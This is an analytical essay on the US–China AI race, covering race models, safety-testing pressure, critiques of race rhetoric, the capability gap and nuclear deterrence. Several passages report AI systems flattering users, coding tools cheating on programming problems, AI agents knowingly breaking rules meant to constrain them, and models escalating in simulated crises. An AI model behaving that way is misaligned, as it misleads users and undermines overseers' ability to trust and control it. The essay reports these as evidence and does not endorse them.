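Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show how safety research could backfire. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of an accident that would harm both sides.

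Suppose the powerful version of an AI system has a 20 per cent chance of disaster and the weaker one 2 per cent, and a cautious state deploys the weaker one. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful version to 10 per cent. If the state finds that acceptable and switches, its risk rises from 2 to 10 per cent. Economists call this risk compensation. Once the state is using the powerful version, further research does reduce the total risk, because the state has nothing more dangerous to switch to. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to reduce risk when the rivals are bitter enemies, who would deploy the powerful version anyway.

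This complicates one of Rendall and colleagues' main recommendations, that a state which finds ways to align AI should share them. They argue that no country wants its rival to lose control of its AI, and note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Those locks made existing weapons safer, but an alignment technique might also persuade a government to deploy a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

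The model also has implications for export controls. A follower that is far behind gives up, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a capable follower that greatly fears its rival's victory will gamble on unsafe technology. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk. If enmity is only moderate, or the follower is weak, catching up raises the risk. Drexel's warning about two evenly matched rivals therefore holds only in some conditions. Export controls that leave China behind but still within reach of the lead could make it most tempted to cut corners on safety.

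### Evidence that competition lowers safety effort

The models assume that speed and safety conflict, and Brundage offers evidence that competition already affects how companies handle this trade-off. Reports on new frontier models in 2025 typically described external testing lasting a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held a model back for many months. Better testing methods could explain part of the change, but Brundage argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be catching more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding tools cheated on programming problems.

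Brundage also notes that the published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. These clauses spread the standards of the least careful developer to the rest. They also fit a stag hunt, where a company is willing to be careful as long as its competitors are.

This evidence suggests that commercial pressure shortens testing, but it does not measure the effect because it includes no comparison with companies under less pressure. Total spending on safety may also have grown even as each test became shorter. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents in 2026 in which AI agents knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. Those incidents confirm that developers have trouble controlling their agents, but they do not show that competition made the problem worse.

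The companies in Brundage's examples are also American firms competing mainly with one another, so evidence about governments has to come from earlier technologies. Stafford and colleagues recall that the United States began its atomic bomb project partly from fear of a German bomb, and that physicists still worried about a catastrophe when the country tested its first bomb in 1945. President Eisenhower later let American commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without consulting him, although he knew this raised the risk that "something foolish down the chain of command" would start a nuclear war. Both cases support the claim that rivalry leads states to accept shared risks. But scholars remember these cases because they were dramatic, and they are weak evidence of how often rivalry has this effect.

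### The case for moving faster

Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection as Brundage that a long, uncertain approach to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. States go to war through misjudgement, and they misjudge most when they cannot tell what a rival has or intends. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The uncertainty could be worse with AI, because nobody can count algorithms the way they count missiles. Kreps therefore thinks faster progress, if rivals can observe it, might steady relations by giving everyone similar expectations.

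AGI itself might also help. Kreps describes it as "cognitive infrastructure" for forecasting how a crisis could unfold. Before a blockade, for example, leaders could use it to predict how the other side would interpret the move. Governments and companies would run their own systems but agree on common ways to test them and report the results. Kreps accepts that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it.

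Much of the benefit in this argument comes from openness rather than speed. If rivals could not observe a rapid advance, they would be more frightened and have less time to find out what was happening. Openness does not prevent accidents, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model it often makes them more likely. Kreps and Brundage have partly different concerns, since Kreps worries about governments misreading each other and Brundage worries about systems that fail or fall into the wrong hands.

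Kreps and Brundage also expect different timetables. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so moving faster could avoid decades of uncertainty. If Brundage is right about 2027, moving faster would avoid little uncertainty and mostly take time away from testing.

### Military crises

A race could also leave leaders less time to respond in a crisis. In 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and sent American share prices into a sudden "flash crash". Brundage fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to each other's moves before any leader understands what is happening. Leaders in past crises had at least some time to talk and think, but a government that insisted on keeping that time might worry about losing to one that did not.

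Rendall and colleagues fear that the same pressure could lead a weaker nuclear state to automate its launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automated advice might be less emotional than human judgement, but it might also miss what people grasp intuitively. They cite Kenneth Payne's suggestion that, in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI built to assume rational opponents could have made mistakes that officials avoided.

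Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in simulated crises. According to Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, earlier studies found that models often escalate and are less predictable than people. Many of those studies had models play wargames against each other. Because a long game makes it hard to see what drives a decision, Chupilkin used a simpler design. A model played the leader of a nuclear-armed country and rated from 0 to 100 whether it would order an invasion. Each of the five scenarios included seven facts that could take one of two values, such as a high or low chance of victory, which made 640 versions in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered each version 100 times.

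The average score was 34.9, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Strong public support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. International condemnation, the most influential of the costs, lowered it by nearly 10. Civilian deaths had the smallest effect. A closing window of opportunity, a powerful motive in theories of preventive war, made little difference in most scenarios.

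The choice of model mattered more than any of these facts. GPT-4o averaged 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 39.1, so two governments that relied on different models would have received very different advice. Both models are several generations old as of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

The questions also had flaws. One scenario resembled a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and another resembled an American defence of it. The defence scenario received the highest average score, 43.4, but its final question was whether to invade "Country B", which was the ally under attack. The model may have responded to the question's apparent intent rather than its wording.

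The experiment does not test the claim about decision time. The model faced no opponent and no deadline, and no human leaders answered the same questions for comparison. A better test would put officials in a simulated crisis with AI advisers, vary how long they had to decide, and record how often they acted on a false alarm.

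## The case that the word "race" misdescribes the competition

In the models in the last section, both countries pursue the same goal, and each decides how much care to sacrifice to reach it first. Some scholars doubt that this describes the United States and China. One objection is that the competition lacks features that a race, or an arms race, must have. The other, from constructivists, is that Americans who talk about a race help to create the rivalry they describe. A person can accept either objection without the other.

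### What counts as an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) tested AI against Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. Wallace required two or more countries to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of pressure from each other and not for domestic reasons. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other's. Military budgets have historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 to 25.

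Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions of comparable strength and linked policies for an arms race, but found their military spending on AI far too small to qualify. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Private companies spend much more, but mostly on things other than weapons, so including their money would weaken the case for calling this an arms race.

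The 0.7 per cent figure is a share, but Wallace's test concerns growth. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, evidently using a narrower count than Bloomberg's. That is about 31 per cent a year before inflation, well above Wallace's threshold. But an extra $1 billion adds only about 0.14 per cent to a defence budget of $700 billion. AI therefore passes the test on AI spending alone but fails it on total military spending, which is what Wallace had in mind. A full test would also need Chinese figures, since both countries have to speed up together.

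Scharre thought "security dilemma" a better description than "arms race", because two states can leave each other worse off without abnormal levels of spending. In the First World War, Germany developed poison gas partly because it feared French work on the same weapon. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant advantage. Scharre feared a similar result if armed forces automate more and more decisions to keep up with each other's speed. Biologists use "arms race" more loosely, for the runaway adaptation of predators and prey, and Scharre accepted that this meaning fits a contest over speed.

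In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because, in its everyday sense, it implies a finish line. The space race had the Moon landing, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to win in AI "just like we won the space race". Arbel and Tokson see no equivalent in AI unless the winner permanently disables its rival by conquest or the threat of annihilation. They argue that officials who mean this should say so publicly. A leader's advances can also help its rivals. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept its methods quiet, but competitors learned that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

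This objection fails if AI can give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, because gaining that advantage would be a finish line. In a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, the writer Dan Wang accepts that AI matters but doubts that it will give anyone such an advantage. Wang prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which includes building power stations, reviving manufacturing and getting workers to use the technology.

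### Five races

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND keep the word but think Washington is watching only one race out of five. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe them as follows:

| Race | What it involves | Where the United States stands |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Reaching AGI first | A narrow and fragile lead, with Chinese models months behind |
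| National security | Getting AI into armed forces and intelligence agencies | Slow procurement and no early access to new models, while China can direct its companies |
| The economy | Spreading AI through industry and managing the disruption | Strong in software, behind in industrial robots and automated factories |
| The global technology stack | Supplying other countries' chips, data centres and standards | Focused on wealthy partners, while China offers poorer countries subsidised systems |
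| The race to the bottom | Cutting corners on safety | A race both countries should avoid |

Separating the races helps explain disagreements that otherwise look like confusion. Selling Nvidia chips to China could help American companies in the fourth race and hurt them in the first, so two officials who both want to "win" can disagree about whether to allow the sales. The scheme is imperfect, though. Nobody wants to win the fifth race, and Ding's comparison of civil-military integration contradicts the claim that China has the advantage in the second.

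A single measure also cannot cover several races. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that careful selection can support any story. By January 2026 Kahl had become more sceptical of the whole idea of a race, and argued in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* that neither country could achieve true dominance in technology, despite America's large lead in compute.

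### The race as a story

The constructivist objection predates ChatGPT. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. They thought the rhetoric also reflected real changes in strategy, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead in AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has since taken a stronger position. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he calls the US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction". A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the race narrative almost only in the West. The title of a later article summarises his alternative view: *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

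The Transformer article, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, draws on a paper Liu wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others about who has promoted the story of a race. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly asked for billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI, telling American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose SB 1047, which would have required safety tests of powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would let China take the lead.

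Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this belief turns officials' ordinary weighing of a rule's costs and benefits into a question of national survival. The belief makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, rules slow innovation considerably, and the extra speed adds more to security than the lost oversight takes away. Abiri disputes all three conditions. Part of the evidence on the second comes from environmental regulation, where studies found generally small effects on competitiveness and some rules led firms to invent cleaner technology. The analogy is imperfect because a limit on exhaust fumes gives engineers a clear target, while there is not yet an agreed way to test whether a frontier model is safe.

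Race talk could also create a real race. Arbel and Tokson say the metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma, because each government takes the other's spending as proof that the race is on. Rendall and colleagues add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race story becomes widely accepted. There is a little direct evidence of this. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was in Shanghai when Washington published its Action Plan in 2025. At a meeting, she heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

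In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, Kerry McInerney argues that the arms-race narrative contains anti-Chinese racial rhetoric that earlier critics mostly overlooked. Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) argue in *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* that the United States, China and the European Union tell such different stories about AI that they adopt conflicting policies and struggle to coordinate.

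Talk of a race may make it easier to pass a policy, but it does not determine which one. American companies and administrations have used it to justify very different policies on chips. Anthropic has cited the danger of China getting ahead as a reason for tighter controls, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The Biden administration restricted chips and the Trump administration has approved large sales, both in the name of the race.

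### What China wants from AI

Whether "race" is the right word depends partly on whether China is pursuing the same goal as the United States. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI but want to use AI to improve many industries and services, including manufacturing, health care and government (Chan 2026). Chinese developers concentrate on getting more out of limited compute, winning users with open-weight models, and putting AI into physical machines. The Chinese company Unitree, for example, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, far less than the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone.

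Official documents support Chan. Liu found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI Plus policy. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has not pooled the country's compute, which a state programme to build AGI would probably require. Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term for AGI, which is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", sounds less momentous than the English one. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, which they think will need a body that can act in the physical world.

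There is also evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's best models trail America's by months, and it is hard to stay that close to the frontier without aiming for it. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of training on the outputs of American models, but Chan told the committee that this does not fully explain the laboratories' progress. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki 2025) reports that at a dialogue in Tokyo, an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university said the big companies are pursuing AGI but the idea does not drive Party policy.

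Chinese leaders have used competitive language too. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. Abiri also sees a milder Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice. In its July 2023 rules on generative AI, Beijing dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and the demand that systems uphold "core socialist values". These examples count against the claim that race talk is almost entirely Western, but none mentions AGI.

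The evidence suggests that China is competing hard for a leading position without basing its policy on a point at which one country wins. Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chips is stronger evidence of this than its documents. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would be unlikely to leave hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in Hong Kong warehouses during a shortage.

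China's priorities could still change. Chan attributes them partly to Beijing's policy and partly to a lack of chips and capital, so a lab that focuses on efficiency today might try to build the largest possible model if it had the hardware. China is also running what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips. Sullivan and Feldman consider the possibility that China invests moderately in frontier research, and warn that this would make it more likely to follow the United States closely or even catch up unexpectedly.

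### Scholars in China

Chinese scholars do not share a single view of the race. Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, rejects the common comparison with the Manhattan Project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that a commission advising the US Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in 2024. Li replied in a December 2025 article for China-US Focus that the original project succeeded because of specific historical conditions, and that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough does not suit the way AI develops or the way countries compete over it.

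Zhang Monan, of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, sees the cause in American politics. Zhang argued in April 2026 that a right-wing movement in Silicon Valley had formed a "tech-political complex" with the Trump administration, and that it was pushing for deregulation, military use of civilian technology and a technological blockade of China. Zhang's argument is close to Abiri's and Ó hÉigeartaigh's about who benefits, but puts more weight on nationalism.

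*China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) is much readier to call the competition a race. Qi Haotian, of Peking University, writes that China says it does not want an AI arms race and senior American officers have signalled restraint, but neither side is willing to look weak. The two could "win the race but lose security". Qi also thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a term. In a pure security dilemma, both states would be content to keep what they have, but Qi believes China and the United States each hope to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. If so, reassurance alone will not end the competition, and Scharre's preferred description is also incomplete.

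Qi nevertheless sees a basis for cooperation in the dangers both countries face, and proposes a hotline with a narrow purpose. Officials would use it to establish whether an AI-related anomaly was real, faked or spreading, and would leave blame for later. Each side would quickly send a few agreed facts, such as when the incident happened, which sector it affected and how confident investigators were about its source.

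In *Beyond the AI Race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University treats the race as a way of framing relations between the United States and China. Xiao observes that people once saw AI mainly as a source of growth and technical progress, and that the language of a race now defines the discussion between the two countries. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy has also published Sun Chenghao's *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities* and an article by Zhao Minghao on how the United States is stepping up its competition with China in AI. Zhao draws lessons from Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025.

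In essays from 2019 and 2020, Yan Xuetong, also at Tsinghua, described a world with two leading powers whose rivalry centres on digital technology more than ideology, and he expected an uneasy peace between them. On this view, competition over AI follows from the distribution of power, and calling it something other than a race would make little difference.

Scholars in China cannot openly attack the Party's strategy, so their published disagreements probably understate the real ones. Abiri notes that Beijing deliberates in secret, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules. If these authors do not mention a Chinese AGI programme, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

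American writers face different pressures. Sacks calls it "an open secret" in Washington that mentioning China helps to get almost anything done, which gives authors a reason to present their proposals as ways to beat China. Funding also links many of the participants. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Liu's article says both institutions helped shape the Biden administration's thinking.

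### Rivalry under any other name

Realists reply that the United States and China would compete whether or not anyone called it a race. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, traces technological competition to the two countries' different preferences about world order. In this account, AI is a means of gaining the power to shape that order, and "tech-races are about politics". Niall Ferguson, in *AI and Global Security* (2026), sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. History gives the realists some support, since alarm in Washington began with a Chinese government plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

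In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), Verity Harding considers competition between nations over AI inevitable but argues that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, adds that domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as firmly as real geopolitical need. Under Wallace's definition, a competition driven by domestic pressures would not count as an arms race.

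President Trump's decisions in 2026 are a partial test of whether race talk changes policy. On 21 May he called off the signing of an AI order hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Associated Press, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). The order would have created a voluntary system for companies to share new models with the government before release (Semafor, *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order*, 2026). Less than two weeks later he approved an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026).

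In this case the appeal to the race delayed a policy but did not stop it. Even the delay is hard to attribute to that appeal, because PYMNTS relays reports that prominent technology executives had questioned parts of the order. Comparing the May draft with the final text would show whether the objections weakened the order.

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), Trump answered a day later that "whoever wins AI wins". Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. If the race story were only a tool for companies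 that want fewer rules, it should have lost force when their leaders asked for restraint, but the president used it against them.

Politicians may also use talk of a race to justify decisions they have already made. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that the revocation had been right, although the timing makes it unlikely that R1 prompted the decision. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws after supporters warned of losing to China, but the ban never became law.

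Stronger evidence would have to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the facts. Researchers could give legislative staff the same information about Chinese AI, describe it to some as a race and to others as economic competition, and ask which regulations they would support. They could also check whether policy changes follow surges in race talk when no new Chinese model or American lobbying campaign could explain both. For China, the most useful evidence would be internal documents showing that officials changed their AI budgets or began to pool compute because of what American officials said rather than the export controls they had imposed.

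## Would a lead in AI be lasting and decisive?

The word "race" fits the competition best if the first country to reach some level of AI gains an advantage its rivals cannot undo. The idea of such an advantage combines two predictions, that the leader will stay ahead and that its lead will let it coerce nuclear-armed rivals. Either could be true without the other. A country could lead for decades without being able to threaten a nuclear power's survival. But even a few months' lead would be enough to coerce a rival if it allowed a strike that left the other side unable to retaliate.

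### The gap in 2026

Researchers usually express the gap between American and Chinese models in months. They test models on benchmarks (standard sets of problems) and estimate how long ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, a research group, merges scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models given different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model from June 2026 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

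| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber-attack tasks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |

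The last row is indirect evidence about China, because the best open-weight models are Chinese but some Chinese models are closed. A reasonable estimate of the gap for 2026 is therefore four to eight months. It may now be growing. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that it could reach nine months, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Estimates of China's lag differ partly because models are released at irregular intervals. Suppose a Chinese model appears in July and scores between an American model from January and a better one from April. It is six months behind if measured from the first and three months behind if measured from the second. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' results and measure the distance between them.

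Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent in April. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June was 6 per cent, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent, also "the lowest on record". These sources are measuring different things, since 6 per cent could not otherwise be a record low two months after a figure of 2.7 per cent.

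Percentages also depend heavily on how hard the tests are. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Mythos Preview 93. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, which developers could not have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80. Averaging many tests on which both models score near the maximum produces a small gap, even if one model is far better at difficult work.

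Developers' own claims need similar caution. Moonshot said its Kimi K3, released in July, was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). British and American government testers at UK AISI and CAISI examined only its hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of exploiting browser flaws, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

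All these figures describe models that developers have released or are about to release. American companies are also testing stronger models, and outsiders cannot measure how far ahead those are of whatever Chinese companies are testing.

The gap in computing power is much larger. The United States had five times as much as China in May 2025, according to Segal's figures, which measure the performance of clusters of AI processors. Figures split by country can miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The gap in private investment is even wider. The Next Web reported Stanford figures of $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China, excluding state funding. So far, these advantages have given the United States a lead of only months.

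### How followers catch up

Following costs less than leading, partly because a follower already knows what works. DeepSeek, for example, knew that reasoning models worked once OpenAI had released one. Followers also learn from published papers and from researchers who move between employers and countries. The United States attracts the most talented AI researchers, but Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers.

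Open-weight models help followers catch up because anyone can study and build on them. But the best ones are now Chinese, so they do more to help other countries keep up with China than to help China catch the United States.

Distillation gives Chinese developers more direct access to American progress, because they can train their own models on an American model's answers. Anthropic says Chinese rivals are closing the gap quickly by doing this without permission (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, since it sells the models and was asking for tighter export controls. Distillation can also only help developers catch up so far, because they cannot get answers from a model that its owner keeps private.

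Espionage could get around that limit. A spy who copied a model's parameters would obtain the finished system, and one who stole training methods could help a rival build the next one. The rival would still need enough chips to use either. How much espionage has contributed to Chinese models is unknown.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capabilities into those it produces with its own chips, people and data and those it derives from the United States. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models to do research. The distinction matters because the two would respond differently if American companies slowed down. Progress that depends on American models would slow too, while progress from Chinese resources would continue and narrow the gap.

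### Why the gap could widen

The United States has produced every frontier model since 2023, so in one sense its lead has lasted, but it has had each new ability to itself for only a few months. For a state hoping to dominate others, the length of that period matters more than how many years it has led.

If AI takes over more of AI research, a lead of the same number of months could mean a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of the effect. A leading model from June 2024 scored 130, and one from August 2025 scored 150, a rise of about 18 points a year. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind, which implies a pace of 24 points a year. At the earlier pace, a four-month lead would have been only about 6 points. These figures are averages over a few irregular releases, so they suggest that progress has sped up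 but don't establish it.

A leader could also make itself harder to copy by keeping its best models private and blocking distillation. Chinese companies may lose access to foreign computing power as well. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

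The best evidence on whether the lead will last would come from repeatedly testing both countries' most capable models, including unreleased ones, on problems their developers have never seen. If American companies automated most of their research and Chinese models still stayed within a few months of theirs, the case for a runaway lead would be much weaker. A lag that grew even though Chinese developers kept their access to chips and American models would support that case. If the lag grew only after they lost that access, it would show that the lead depended on denying it to them.

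### Could a leader disarm a nuclear power?

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND identified five hard problems that AGI poses for national security. AGI could suddenly produce decisive "wonder weapons", shift the balance of power between countries, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, create artificial agents that themselves threaten security, or make relations between states less stable. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon thinks the first two are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or an attack on a rival's AI programme. He is more worried about weapons in the hands of small groups, and to some extent about instability.

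His argument starts with nuclear weapons. Until 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities at will. A nuclear state can destroy them without winning on the battlefield. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it dangerous to invade. An AI-driven economic boom would not remove that danger, because the United States is already vastly richer than North Korea.

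To escape the threat of retaliation, a state would need either to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before they could be used or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible, for several reasons:

- **Nobody can rehearse the attack.** It would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Suppose an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and each attempt was independent. There would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived. A real attacker would not even know the 99 per cent figure, because it could not test thousands of connected steps under realistic conditions.
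- **The defender has cheaper countermeasures.** It can build decoys, keep command systems off outside networks, and move its forces. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.
- **The defender can randomise.** If a commander privately tosses a coin to choose a route, no amount of intelligence lets a rival predict it without information about the toss.
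- **Warheads do not have to travel by missile.** Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that agents had smuggled into a city, or an underwater drone released near a port. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields.

Cyber-attacks could disable a nuclear command system without any explosions, but probably only for a time. To remove the threat, an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

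Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon draws on, reaches a similar conclusion. It concentrates on sensor fusion, or combining readings from many sensors into one picture of where the weapons are. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that missing information and complexity make the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike impossible to compute, possibly even for quantum computers. Decoys make it harder still. The point about missing information seems stronger than the one about complexity, because better algorithms can make some apparently hard calculations easier but cannot recover facts that no sensor has recorded.

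Fearon allows that no countermeasure would help if AI could control the minds of enemy leaders and officers. But he thinks a debate cannot guide policy if one side can imagine any power for AI. Even if such powers were coming, racing to get them would make little sense, because citizens could not trust their own government with them.

### Whether defenders would adapt in time

Those who argue that a lead could be decisive can reply that even available countermeasures take time to deploy. Governments take decades to replace submarines and command systems. If AI compressed many years of military research into one, a defender might not learn that its forces were exposed until the leader could already strike them. Fearon accepts that time lags could matter, and says that how fast a country responds depends on its politics and organisations.

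The attacker faces delays as well. An AI system might design a better sensor in a day, but factories would have to build thousands of them, and armed forces would have to install them and learn to use them. Much of this would be visible. The defender only needs to keep enough warheads safe to make an attack intolerable, which doesn't require matching the attacker's weapons one for one. An attacker whose models were four to eight months ahead would therefore have to build and deploy a new arsenal before its rival had similar AI and could prepare a response. The reply is more persuasive for cyber weapons, which need no factories, and for countries whose nuclear forces are small or already exposed.

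A lead could still be valuable in conflicts where neither side is trying to conquer a nuclear state. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid a stronger opponent. Better conventional weapons could matter a great deal in a fight over less vital territory. For example, China might use AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AI will generally favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, but an unmatched ability to disable an enemy's communications could help an attacker at least for a while.

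Even if Fearon's reassurance holds, states that fear for their deterrent will probably build more weapons and protect them in dangerous ways, such as hiding bombs abroad or launching missiles that nobody can recall. Deterrence might survive, but accidents would be more likely, partly because the leading state tried to escape deterrence.

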